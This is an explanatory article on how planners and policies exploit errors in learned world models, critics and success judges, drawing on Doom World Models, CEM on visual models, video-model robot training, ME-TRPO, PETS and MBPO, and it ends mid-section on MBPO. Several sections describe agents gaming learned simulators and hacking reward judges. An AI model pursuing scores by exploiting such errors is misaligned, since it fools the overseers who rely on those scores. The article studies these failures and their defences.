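# How planners exploit errors in learned world models and value functions

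## How agents plan with learned models, and why search finds the mistakes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to choose actions in an environment such as a video game or a simulated robot. The agent receives a number called the reward after each action and learns to make the total reward as large as possible. Trial and error in the real environment is slow and, for a robot, expensive. Many agents therefore first learn a substitute for the environment, a neural network that predicts what an action will lead to or how much reward will follow. The agent then looks for actions that score well according to the network's predictions.

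A network trained on limited experience makes errors, and a search for high-scoring actions tends to pick actions the network overrates, because these score higher than equally good actions that it rates correctly. Researchers call this model exploitation, meaning behaviour that scores well under a learned model because of the model's errors. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) and some other papers also use the phrase for any ordinary use of a model to improve behaviour. The problem appeared in a 2018 agent that trained inside its own learned copy of the game Doom and did far worse in the game itself, and it still occurs in the robot planners of 2026.

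### States, actions and return

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) sets out the basic loop. The agent observes a state s, which describes the environment at one moment. For a walking robot, this might be the angles and speeds of its joints. The agent takes an action a, and the environment responds with a reward r and a next state s′. A policy π is the rule that picks an action in each state.

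Agents that cared only for the next reward would miss anything that pays off late, so the usual objective is the return, a sum over the whole run in which later rewards count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number just below 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 100 steps adds about 0.37 to the return. The value of a policy is its average return, and designers prefer policies with higher values.

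Some planners use a goal instead of rewards. The goal is often an image of the desired situation, and a cost function measures how far a predicted outcome is from it. These planners search for a low cost rather than a high return, so underestimating a cost does the same harm as overestimating a return.

### The world model and the critic

These agents learn a world model, a value function, or both. A world model, also known as a learned dynamics model, takes a state and an action and predicts the next state, and often the reward as well. Training adjusts the network until its predictions come close to the outcomes in recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, the action the agent took, the reward and the next state. To look further ahead, a program feeds the predicted state back into the model with the next action, and repeats this for as many steps as it needs. The resulting sequence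 of states is called a rollout. Each step starts from the previous prediction, so small errors can compound, and the model may eventually be working from states that no recording contains.

When the agent's input is a camera image, predicting every pixel is wasteful. A latent world model uses an encoder, a network that compresses the image into a much shorter list of numbers called features, and makes its predictions in those features. DINO-WM, which several 2026 experiments use, has an encoder that was trained on images beforehand and then frozen. Given a goal image, the cost of a plan is essentially the squared distance between the features the model predicts for the end of the plan and the features the encoder produces for the goal.

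A critic (or value function, or Q-function) skips the intermediate states and estimates future reward directly. Q(s, a) is its estimate of the return that follows if the agent takes action a in state s and acts well from then on. One could train a critic by waiting until each run ends and adding up the rewards. The more common method uses a relation, the Bellman equation, that the true values satisfy:

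Q(s, a) = average of [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ], with the maximum over all next actions a′

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available afterwards. The Bellman update turns this into a training rule. For each recorded transition, it computes a target, y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), and moves the current estimate Q(s, a) some fraction of the way towards y.

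Suppose the reward is 1, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the critic values the current action at 7 and the best next action at 10. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the estimate rises from 7 to 7.3. Using the critic's own estimate of the next state in the target is called bootstrapping. If the best next action is really worth only 5, the correct target is 5.5 and the estimate should have fallen. The update has copied an error from one state to the state before it, and later updates can carry it further back. Taking the maximum over next actions also tends to select those the critic overrates most. This is a serious problem when the critic learns from a fixed dataset, because it gets no new experience to correct its errors.

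### Planning at each decision, or training a policy in imagination

An agent can optimize against these networks in two ways, which Murphy's survey treats under the headings of decision-time and background planning.

In decision-time planning, the agent searches for a new plan each time it has to act. A planner proposes sequences of actions, rolls each one out in the world model, adds up the predicted rewards and picks the sequence with the highest total. Because rollouts have limited length, some planners add a critic's estimate of the rewards that would follow the last predicted state. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) used model predictive control, a widespread practice in which the agent carries out only the first action of the best sequence, observes the real state that results, and plans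 again. Replanning limits the damage a bad prediction can do, but a single bad action can be enough to make a robot fall over.

Background planning happens before the agent has to act, and its best-known example is the Dreamer family of agents. Dreamer compresses the agent's past observations into a latent state, lets a policy network choose actions, and uses the world model to predict the latent states and rewards that would follow. A critic learns from these imagined rollouts and estimates the rewards beyond their end, and training changes the policy to raise the predicted total. Once trained, the policy chooses actions immediately, without search. But training is itself a search, over network weights instead of action sequences, and if it runs long enough in a faulty model, it can teach the policy a habit that works only in that model.

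### The cross-entropy method

The most common decision-time planner in this literature is the cross-entropy method (CEM), which needs only a score from the world model for each candidate. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) gives the settings that two released latent world models use. With those settings, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Start from a broad normal distribution over action sequences, with a mean and a spread for every action in the sequence.
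2. Draw 300 sequences from it.
3. Roll out each sequence in the world model and compute its predicted cost.
4. Keep the 30 sequences with the lowest predicted cost.
5. Refit the distribution, so that its mean and spread match those 30.
6. Repeat from the second step, 30 times in all, and return the final mean as the plan.

A single plan thus requires 9,000 predictions. The distribution starts wide and narrows around whatever region keeps producing good scores. If the scores are accurate, that region contains good plans. But a sequence can also make the top 30 because the model scores it too favourably, and the procedure cannot distinguish such a sequence from a good one. Each refit centres the next 300 draws on the top 30, so once the search finds a region that the model scores too favourably, it samples there more and more.

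### Why the errors do not average out

Even if a learned model's errors are small and average out across all plans, the plan that scores highest tends to be overrated, because overrating a plan makes it more likely to score highest. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect in decision analysis, where companies rank investments by estimated value and are then regularly disappointed by the one they pick.

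Their simplest example has three options, each with a true value of 0, and estimates with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, and with ten options the highest averages 1.54. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces these figures and proves the general result in two steps. The proof defines the chosen option as the one with the highest estimate and the best option as the one with the highest true value.

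- The true value of the chosen option is at most that of the best option. The chosen option's estimate therefore exceeds its own true value by at least as much as it exceeds the best option's true value.
- The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the best option's estimate, because that is why it won. It therefore exceeds the best option's true value by at least as much as the best option's own estimate does, and that last difference is zero on average.

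So the disappointment can never be negative on average, whatever the true values are.

A planner compares many more than ten options. If 100 plans are all worth 0 and their scoring errors are standard normal, the highest-scoring plan appears to be worth about 2.5. With 1,000 plans it appears to be worth about 3.2, and with 10,000 about 3.9. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to CEM on visual world models and gives the apparent gain as about σ√(2 log N), for N candidates whose errors have standard deviation σ. The formula describes how the gain grows but is somewhat high for modest N, giving 3.0 at N = 100 instead of 2.5. It also assumes that the candidates are fixed in advance, whereas CEM chooses later candidates based on earlier scores. Jia and colleagues therefore treat their results as predictions to test on the planner, not guarantees.

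Two conditions weaken the curse. The first is a real difference between the options. If one plan is far better than the rest, the planner usually chooses it because it is better, and the plan's own estimate is unbiased. This protection is weaker than Smith and Winkler first reported. For three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, their 2007 correction to the article raised the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54.

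The other condition is that the errors are shared. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, and the planner picks an option with such an estimate. If both estimates always err together, the chance is 50%, and the chosen option's estimate is right on average. A world model that misplaces every outcome by the same amount can therefore still rank plans correctly. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026) works this out for latent models. A prediction error common to all candidates acts roughly like a shift of the goal and rarely changes the choice unless it is large, yet the usual measure of prediction error counts it in full. Bad choices come from the part of the error that differs between plans, which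 a model's average accuracy measures poorly.

### Unfamiliar plans

In the example with 100 equal plans, the chosen plan does worse than predicted, but this does no harm because every other plan would also have earned 0. Model errors do harm only when the planner picks an overrated plan over a better one. This happens easily when the model is accurate about some plans and inaccurate about others.

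Suppose that ninety plans resemble the recorded experience and have a true value of 1, and the model scores them with an error of standard deviation 0.1. Ten other plans are unfamiliar and have a true value of 0, and the error on their scores has standard deviation 2. The errors average zero in both groups. The best familiar plan scores about 1.25. Each unfamiliar plan has roughly a 27% chance of beating that score, so the chance that at least one of the ten does is about 95%. When that happens, the top-scoring plan is an unfamiliar one, with an average score of about 3 and a true value of 0. Picking a plan at random gives an average true value of 0.9, while picking the top-scoring plan gives about 0.05.

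The size of the search matters as much as the quality of the model. In the table, only the number of plans compared changes, while the model and the ratio of nine familiar plans to each unfamiliar one stay the same.

| Plans compared | Chance that an unfamiliar plan wins | Average score of the winner | Average true worth of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 28% | 1.5 | 0.72 |
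| 100 | 95% | 3.1 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 5.0 | 0.00 |

Tested on randomly chosen plans, this model would be nearly exact nine times out of ten. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) makes the same argument about policies that organizations derive from data: a model may perform well overall and still overestimate outcomes for a small subset of cases, which the optimizer will systematically select.

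Inputs unlike a network's training data are called out-of-distribution. Training constrains the network's predictions only where there is recorded data. Elsewhere, the predictions depend on how the network happens to extrapolate, and they may be far too high or too low. A planner that is free to try any sequence of actions will propose many that are not in the data, such as long runs of extreme motor commands.

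### Estimating the size of the error

Smith and Winkler's remedy was to combine each estimate with a prior expectation, giving the estimate less weight the noisier it is. This works well on the 100 plans. If we assume beforehand that plans are worth 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, the standard formula divides each score by 1 plus the variance of its error. An unfamiliar plan's score of 3.1 shrinks by a factor of 5, to 0.62, while a familiar plan's score of 1.25 shrinks by 1%, to about 1.24. An unfamiliar plan would now need a score above 6 to be chosen, which happens in about 1% of draws.

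The calculation used the size of the error on each score, which a planner does not normally know. Ben-Haim raises the same difficulty about the remedy in general, saying it is unclear where the probability distributions are supposed to come from. For learned models, much of the work on defences is an attempt to answer that question.

Chua and colleagues separate two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the environment, such as sensor noise, and more data will not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data and would vanish with enough of it, so it is the kind that identifies unfamiliar plans. A single network cannot reliably measure epistemic uncertainty, even if it is trained to output a spread along with each prediction, because Chua and colleagues point out that this spread takes arbitrary values on out-of-distribution inputs.

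Their alternative was an ensemble of five networks, each trained on its own random resample of the recorded transitions. Where data are plentiful, the networks fit similar data and make nearly the same predictions. Far from the data, nothing forces them to agree, so their predictions diverge. This disagreement serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Plan2Explore, an agent that the Physical Intelligence Team describes, seeks out states where its ensemble disagrees so that it can collect data there. A cautious planner instead lowers the scores of plans on which the networks disagree.

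Disagreement between networks is only a proxy for error. Networks of the same design, trained on overlapping data, can make the same wrong prediction, in which case they disagree little. When a planner penalizes disagreement, its search favors plans that all the networks overrate. Experiments are needed to measure how often this happens.

### The signature of exploitation

In the table above, the predicted return of the chosen plan rises as the search grows, while its real return falls. This pattern is the sign of exploitation. With ordinary inaccuracy, the real return may be lower than predicted, but a harder search still improves it or leaves it unchanged.

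Tian and colleagues looked for this pattern by running CEM on DINO-WM in a navigation task where the agent has to pass through a door in a wall. After every iteration, they executed the current plan in the simulator, starting from the same state each time. The share of the 148 problems solved peaked at 0.56 after 11 iterations and had dropped to 0.39 after 30. The cost measured in the simulator began to rise after iteration 11, but the model's predicted cost kept falling throughout, so the search would have seemed to be converging well if they had not executed the intermediate plans.

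A gap between predicted and actual return is weaker evidence that a planner is exploiting its model. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared the predicted return of each executed plan with the return the agent received. At the shortest planning horizon, every planner's prediction was too high by slightly more than 2. This would be expected from the critic, which was trained to estimate above the average outcome. The error was almost the same for planners that follow the model's gradients and planners that sample at random, so the comparison gave no evidence that the gradient-based optimizer exploited the model more than sampling did. A plan can also fail without a flaw in the model, because CEM may never have sampled a good sequence. A larger search can help in that case, but it tends to make results worse when the model is exploitable.

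## A Doom agent trained inside its own learned simulator

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent to play the video game Doom entirely inside a neural network that imitated the game. In the terms of the previous section, this was background planning. Some of the tricks the agent found in the network did not work in Doom.

In the Take Cover scenario, monsters shoot fireballs at the player from the far side of a room. The player can move left, move right or stand still, and the reward is the number of time steps the player survives. A game ends when the player dies or after 2,100 steps, about 60 seconds. A program solves the task if it survives more than 750 steps on average over 100 games.

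### Building the simulator and the controller

The experiment went as follows.

1. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games in which the player moved at random. Random play survives about 210 steps on average, so the recordings hold roughly two million frames.
2. They trained an encoder to compress each frame into 64 numbers.
3. They trained a recurrent network, a kind of network that carries a memory from one step to the next, on the compressed recordings. From the current 64 numbers, the player's action and its memory, it predicts the next 64 numbers and the probability that the player dies.
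4. They gave this network the same interface as the real game, so that a program could play either one.
5. They evolved a small controller to survive as long as possible inside the network.
6. They ran the finished controller in the real game.

The encoder and the recurrent network together have about 6.1 million parameters, and the controller has 1,088, one weight for each input. Its inputs are 64 numbers describing the current frame and 1,024 from the recurrent network's memory. The controller turns the weighted sum of these inputs into a move.

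For step 5, Ha and Schmidhuber used CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that works much like the cross-entropy method except that it searches over controller weights. Each generation had 64 candidate controllers, each of which played 16 simulated games. The next generation clustered around the candidates that had survived longest. A simulated game ended when the predicted probability of death passed 50%, because this rule proved more stable than drawing deaths at random. A controller that keeps the predicted risk at 40% on every step therefore never dies in the simulator.

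### Fireballs that went out

In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing a single shot during some games. In others, it moved in ways that extinguished fireballs as they began to form, which no movement can do in Doom.

*AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising machine behaviour by Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), classifies the episode as exploiting the environment, a separate category from exploiting a badly chosen reward. Ha and Schmidhuber rewarded the agent for survival time, which was what they wanted it to maximize. The error was in the network that simulated the game, so a better reward would not have helped.

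One of Ha and Schmidhuber's two explanations is that a controller trained in a learned model usually fails because it visits states far from the training data. Their recordings came from random play that mostly ended after a few hundred steps, whereas a successful controller survives for a thousand steps or more and moves purposefully. The recurrent network therefore had few examples of such play to learn from.

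The other explanation is that the controller could read all of the recurrent network's memory through 1,024 of its inputs. In the real game, a player sees only the screen, not the program state that determines when a monster fires. In the learned simulator, the network's memory replaces that program state. Evolution could therefore find weights that respond to particular patterns in the memory and push it towards states from which no fireball follows.

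The Doom experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations. Testing a controller that saw only the 64 numbers encoding the current frame would have helped, since any tricks it still found could not depend on reading the memory. Ha and Schmidhuber did withhold the memory in a car-racing game, where the controller trained in the real environment, and its average score was 632 instead of 906. The memory encodes what is likely to happen next, so withholding it to prevent exploitation would also substantially reduce the controller's performance.

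### Randomness as a defence

Ha and Schmidhuber made the simulator less predictable. In a deterministic simulator, the same actions from the same starting state always lead to the same result, so a trick that works once works every time. With randomness added, the controller has to handle many versions of each situation, and a trick that needs one exact sequence of events tends to fail.

The recurrent network was suited to this because it outputs a probability distribution over the next frame. The distribution is a mixture of five normal distributions, called modes, each with its own probability. Different modes can represent different events, such as a monster firing or not firing. At each step of the game, the simulator picks a mode at random according to these probabilities, then draws the next frame's numbers from that mode.

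A setting called the temperature, written τ, controls how random both draws are. The usual method raises each mode's probability to the power 1/τ, rescales the results to sum to 1, and multiplies the variance within each mode by τ. A temperature of 1 leaves the learned distribution unchanged. Lower temperatures make the most likely mode more probable, and higher ones do the same for unlikely modes.

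Suppose that at each step the network gives a 1% probability to the mode in which a monster fires. At τ = 1, a full game of 2,100 steps would contain about 21 shots. At τ = 1.15 the probability rises to 1.8%, or about 38 shots per game. At τ = 0.5 it drops to about 0.01%, or one shot in five full games, and at τ = 0.1 it is about 1 in 10²⁰. Ha and Schmidhuber observed this effect in their simulator at τ = 0.1, where the monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, because the simulator could not switch from the mode without fireballs to the mode with them.

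They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in 100 real games. The table gives average survival in steps, with the standard deviation across games.

| Temperature | Score in the simulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
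| Random policy | – | 210 ± 108 |
| Best earlier entry on the public leaderboard | – | 820 ± 58 |

The controller trained at a temperature of 0.10 got an almost perfect score in the simulator but did no better than random play in the game. It averaged 193 steps against the random policy's 210, a difference of only about 1.4 standard errors over 100 games. This failure differs from the extinguished fireballs because the controller did not have to find a trick. The simulated monsters at 0.10 would not have fired at any controller, so evolution did not select for the ability to dodge.

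At a temperature of 1.15, the simulator was harder than the game. Fireballs moved more erratically than in Doom, and the player sometimes died for no visible reason. The controller trained at this setting survived longer in the real game than in the simulator and beat the best leaderboard entry. At 1.30, the controller played more cautiously. Its survival time varied much less, but its average was lower, just above the 750-step mark.

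Ha and Schmidhuber had to test in the real game to find the best temperature, 1.15. The simulator's scores fall with every increase in temperature, so those scores alone would have led them to choose 0.10. Choosing the temperature where simulated and real scores are closest also requires real games, and would have led them to 1.30, where the scores differ by 21 steps. Running 500 test games is easy in Doom, but a simulator for a robot is supposed to make such tests unnecessary.

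The best of five noisy scores also tends to overestimate the winner's true performance, for the reason Smith and Winkler gave. Here the effect is probably small, because the controller trained at temperature 1.15 beat the one trained at 1.00 by 224 steps, about three standard errors. But the standard deviations measure variation between games, and a second training run at the same temperature might have produced a better or worse controller.

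*Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), the conference version of the work, describes temperature as a trade-off between realism and exploitability. Raising the temperature does not correct the simulator, which could not keep track of how many monsters were in the room. For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber recommended recording new games with the trained controller and retraining the simulator on them. Later work on goal-reaching planners has tested this approach.

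### Correcting a world model from preferences

New recordings are sometimes expensive or dangerous to collect. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes correcting the world model without new recordings, by asking people which of two imagined rollouts looks more realistic. Most people could not demonstrate expert play, but they can see that a fireball should not vanish or a robot should not pass through a wall.

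The method adapts a technique that developers use to train language models, in which people compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns to score the preferred answer higher. Bhamidipaty and colleagues put the world model in the place of the reward model. The score of a rollout σ is its log-likelihood, that is, how probable the world model considers each of its steps:

ℓ(σ) = sum over steps of log T(s′ | s, a)

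Here T(s′ | s, a) is the probability the model gives to the next state s′ after action a in state s. The model's predicted probability that a person prefers rollout A to rollout B is then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(ℓ(B) − ℓ(A)))

Training lowers the loss −log P, where P is the predicted probability that a person prefers the rollout they chose. Suppose an agent in a maze walks into a wall. It stops in rollout A and passes through the wall in rollout B. If the faulty model gives A a probability of 0.2 and B a probability of 0.8, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8), or 20%. When the person picks A, the loss is −log 0.2, about 1.6, and training reduces it by making A more probable and B less probable. If the model gave A 0.99 and B 0.01, the loss would be about 0.01.

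A person's choice between two rollouts can depend on how the question is worded. Bhamidipaty and colleagues give an example in which two rollouts have the same start and goal. One takes seven steps, and the other takes three by clipping through a wall. If asked which rollout does the task better, a person may well choose the three-step one, and training on that answer would reinforce the clipping. If asked which is more realistic, the same person would choose the seven-step one.

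Each answer to a comparison gives little information, and most imagined steps are already correct, so RENEW focuses its questions where they are likely to matter. It trains three networks, uses their disagreement to estimate epistemic uncertainty, and starts more imagined rollouts in states where the networks disagree most. It measures the disagreement again after each round of training.

The experiments used small puzzles and mazes. Plain preference learning, with questions spread evenly, needed around a million labels to get errors comparable to those of a model trained on 1,000 recorded transitions. The comparison is approximate. The model with a million labels made far smaller errors in a 5×5 sliding-tile puzzle, and the two were about equal in the box-pushing game Sokoban.

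Repairing an existing model took far fewer labels. Bhamidipaty and colleagues pretrained models on 500 transitions for each network, then allowed 1,600 labels. In 10×10 mazes, RENEW raised the share of moves whose outcome the model predicted correctly from 87.6% to 97.2%, while evenly spread questions raised it to 93.2%. The advantage shrank in larger mazes. At 20×20, accuracy rose from 87.9% to 94.9% with RENEW and to 93.2% with evenly spread questions, and the confidence intervals overlap. In Sokoban, with 100,000 labels, RENEW improved the pretrained model, while evenly spread questions made it worse.

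On two control tasks with continuous states, a car that has to climb a hill and a two-link pendulum, RENEW produced worse models than evenly spread questions did in the setup that worked best for both methods. Bhamidipaty and colleagues say that disagreement between networks is a noisier guide to error in such tasks.

The labels in these experiments came from an oracle rather than from people. The oracle is a program that has access to the true dynamics and always picks the imagined state closer to the correct one. Bhamidipaty and colleagues acknowledge that with such an oracle, their method amounts to a diluted form of supervised learning. It is still unknown how well the method works with people, who get tired and disagree with each other.

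They also did not train an agent in the repaired models. They measured only prediction error and disagreement, so it is still a conjecture that a policy would exploit the repaired models less. A 10×10 maze model that predicts 97.2% of moves correctly still makes errors, and one false gap in a wall on the way to the goal is enough for a planner to exploit.

Some errors would also be hard to catch with these questions. Each comparison in the experiments covered a single step, and it is plausible for a Doom monster not to fire in a given step. The absence of fireballs at low temperature becomes noticeable only over hundreds of steps. Because RENEW draws the outcomes to be compared from the model's own predictions, the comparisons also leave out any event that the model never generates. Bhamidipaty and colleagues note that tasks with long-term dependencies may need longer segments.

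### Robots trained inside video models

Since 2025, researchers have applied the Doom approach to robot arms, with a video-generating world model as the simulator. The policy is usually a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. It first learns by imitating human demonstrations. Improving it further by trial and error on a physical robot takes too many attempts, so the policy practises on video that the world model generates in response to its movements, and a second network estimates whether the simulated attempt succeeded.

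In *WMPO*, Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this on a robot that had to fit a square piece onto a stick with 5 mm of clearance. They pretrained a video model on a large public collection of robot recordings, then fine-tuned it on 128 real attempts by the policy, because the public recordings showed mostly successes and the model could not otherwise generate realistic failures. The original policy succeeded in 16 of 30 real trials (53%) and the policy trained in the video model in 21 of 30 (70%), a difference that could be due to chance with so few trials. The evidence is stronger from four tasks in a conventional physics simulator, where the average success rate rose from 33.6% to 47.1% with 128 recorded attempts and to 57.6% with 1,280. Reinforcement learning directly in the environment reached 33.2% and 37.1%, respectively, with the same numbers of attempts.

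These gains show that a policy can learn something useful from an imperfect video model, but several groups report that policies also exploit such models. In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show a grasp that succeeds in the generated video but fails on the real robot, and they argue that training on such videos rewards a policy for exploiting the model's errors. They say these errors arise because the model generates each stretch of video from its own earlier frames, so small mistakes grow, and because the policy drifts away from the behaviour on which the model was trained.

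*PlayWorld* (2026), a study of video models trained on robots' undirected play, reports the pattern of exploitation described earlier. Prolonged training in the video model gradually biased policies towards its errors, so they seemed to improve in the model while their success rate on the real robot fell. These policies were trained on generated images and, unlike the Doom controller, had no access to the simulator's internal memory. Exploitation can evidently occur without that access, which was Ha and Schmidhuber's second explanation for it. Reading the memory may still have made the Doom agent's search easier.

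*WoVR* limits model errors by shortening the imagined part of each attempt. Some rollouts begin near the critical moment, such as just before a grasp that the current policy tends to get wrong, so the model has less time to make errors. Jiang and colleagues also refit the video model once, on 1,000 new attempts by the improved policy. On LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, a policy that started from a single demonstration per task improved from 40.5% to 69.5% success on average. When Jiang's team ran Zhu and colleagues' method with the same number of attempts (2,500 per group of tasks), it reached 50.9%. On the long tasks, that method did not improve on the original 13.8%, while *WoVR* reached 35.8%, as expected if errors build up over long rollouts.

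Refitting the world model has since become a common defence. World-VLA-Loop, described in the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), also trains its world model on the updated policy's rollouts, since a fixed simulator fails most often on states that a changed policy visits. *HaWMPO* (2026) leaves the video unchanged and trains a detector to score how hallucinated each imagined rollout looks. Policy training then uses this score much like an uncertainty penalty.

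A policy can also exploit the judge that decides whether an attempt succeeded. Zhu and colleagues' judge scores short clips from an attempt and counts the attempt as a success if any clip scores above a threshold. They report that the judge has an F1 score above 0.95, a measure that accounts for both missed successes and false alarms, and conclude that this effectively mitigates the problem. But a policy needs only one overrated clip to collect the reward, and the judge's average performance on ordinary attempts is weak evidence of how well it will score the attempts that a policy finds after long training against it. *World-Gymnast* (2026), which uses a general vision-language model as its judge, lists the judge's hallucinations among its limitations and leaves preventing reward hacking to future work.

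Randomness plays a more complicated role in these systems than it did in Doom. Zhu and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues both add mild noise to the frames from which the video model continues, but they do this while training the video model itself, so that it tolerates its own imperfect output. *PlayWorld* comes closer to the Doom result, hypothesizing that randomly varying rollouts act like extra training data and help the policy handle starting positions it has never encountered. *WoVR+* (2026) warns that if the policy's movements become too random during exploration, they lose their smoothness and the video model hallucinates more.

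Noise can also be chosen to make the task harder for the policy. A video generator turns random noise into a clip, and *StressDream* (2026) adjusts that noise until the clip shows a bad outcome. Policies fine-tuned on these pessimistic clips succeeded more often on every task than policies fine-tuned on ordinary ones. But the adjustment is itself optimized against a learned judge, and it sometimes raised the judge's score without meaningfully changing the video. It also cannot produce outcomes the video model has never learned to generate, and *StressDream* gives this as a reason to train video models on failures and rare outcomes as well as successes.

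## Simulated robots planned with learned physics

Control researchers encountered model exploitation, which they call model bias, long before the Doom experiments. *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues, 2018) cites work from the 1990s by Schneider and by Atkeson and Santamaria, and PILCO, a method that Deisenroth and Rasmussen published in 2011. PILCO learns the dynamics with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. Gaussian processes require too much computation for machines with many joints. Neural networks can handle such machines, but their flexibility can make model bias much worse.

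The robots in these experiments exist only in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, or in similar simulated test suites. One is the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner with six joints that earns reward for forward speed. The agent's world model learns to imitate the simulator, so "real return" here means return in the simulator. Researchers can therefore run any plan in both the world model and the simulator and compare the results.

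### Training a policy against an ensemble

In the basic form of background planning, the agent acts in the real environment and trains one network on everything it has recorded. It improves its policy inside that network until the predicted return stops rising, then repeats both stages. When Kurutach's team tried their own method with a single network on Swimmer, a jointed swimming robot, the predicted return rose during each round of policy training while the real return fell.

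The usual way to guard against overfitting is to hold back some data and stop training when results on it get worse. Kurutach and colleagues found that holding back starting states was not enough, because the same network still computed the scores and tended to make the same errors. Their method, ME-TRPO, uses several networks instead.

1. The policy acts in MuJoCo for 3,000 time steps, and the agent adds the results to its recordings.
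2. Five or more networks train on these recordings. They differ only in their initial weights and in the order in which they receive the data.
3. The policy practises in imagined rollouts, and at every step a randomly chosen network predicts the next state.
4. TRPO, an existing algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy, raises the predicted return.
5. After every five updates, the program compares the new policy with the old one in each network separately. Training continues while the new policy does better in more than 70% of the networks, which means at least four out of five.
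6. When the new policy keeps failing this check, the agent returns to step 1 and collects more data.

Choosing one of the five networks at random at each step makes long exploits unreliable. A ten-step exploit that works in only one network succeeds only if the program picks that network ten times in a row, a chance of about one in ten million. Averaging the five predictions worked less well, because the average is still one fixed model with its own errors. With averaging, the policy's performance on the half-cheetah fell late in training.

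ME-TRPO matched the best model-free methods, which learn without a world model, using about 100 times less data. Performance kept improving as Kurutach's team increased the number of networks from one to 5, 10 and 20. But their simulated episodes lasted only 100 or 200 steps. The standard versions of these tasks last 1,000 steps, which gives model errors much more time to grow.

### Planning over an ensemble

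PETS, the method of Chua and colleagues, has no policy network. It uses CEM to plan each action with an ensemble of five networks.

1. The agent records one trial of random actions and trains the networks on it. Each network predicts a normal distribution over the next state.
2. At each decision, CEM proposes action sequences.
3. For each sequence, the program makes 20 copies of the current state, called particles, and assigns each to a network. It draws the particle's next state from that network's distribution, and repeats this to the end of the sequence.
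4. The score of a sequence is the average total reward of its 20 particles.
5. The agent carries out the first action and replans. After the trial, it retrains the networks on all its recordings.

Suppose one of five networks wrongly predicts a return of 10 for a plan, and the other four correctly predict 1. With four particles per network, the plan averages 2.8, so PETS would pick a plan that all five networks rate at 3 instead. But if the faulty network predicted 12, the bad plan would average 3.2 and PETS would pick it. Averaging reduces the error but doesn't remove it, and PETS doesn't lower a plan's score when the networks disagree.

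The particles also protect against planning too far ahead. They spread out over time, so distant rewards become about equally uncertain for every candidate plan and have little effect on which one the planner chooses. Planners with deterministic models lack this protection, and they did poorly on the half-cheetah when Chua's team set the horizon too long.

PETS reached the final performance of PPO, a standard model-free method, in fewer than 100 trials on all four tasks. On the half-cheetah, it needed 125 times less data than PPO and eight times less than Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a more data-efficient model-free method. The learning curves show the highest return so far in each run, so they hide any trials in which the planner did badly after an earlier success.

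*Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues, 2021) compares several types of model. A single network that predicted a distribution did better overall than an ensemble of networks that each predicted one exact state, and an ensemble of networks that each predicted a distribution did best. This is surprising because most of the tasks have no randomness. Lutter and colleagues suggest that the extra variance in the predictions makes the model harder to exploit, much as a higher temperature did in Doom.

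### Short rollouts from real states

Both methods can still go wrong over long rollouts. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced MBPO, which uses shorter rollouts that start from states the agent has really visited. The agent picks one of these states at random, runs its current policy in the world model for k steps, and stores the imagined transitions. SAC then trains the policy and a critic on them, with 20 to 40 updates for every real step. Because the critic estimates the rewards beyond the end of the rollout, even a one-step rollout can help on a task of 1,000 steps.

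Janner's team proved a lower bound on the real return that shows the trade-off in choosing k. It simplifies to

real return ≥ return in the branched rollouts − 2R · [ ε_π γᵏ / (1 − γ)² + k ε_m / (1 − γ) ]

R is the largest possible reward, ε_π measures how far the current policy has moved from the one that collected the data, and ε_m is the model's error on states the current policy visits. The error from starting in states that an older policy reached shrinks as k grows, while the error from the model increases.

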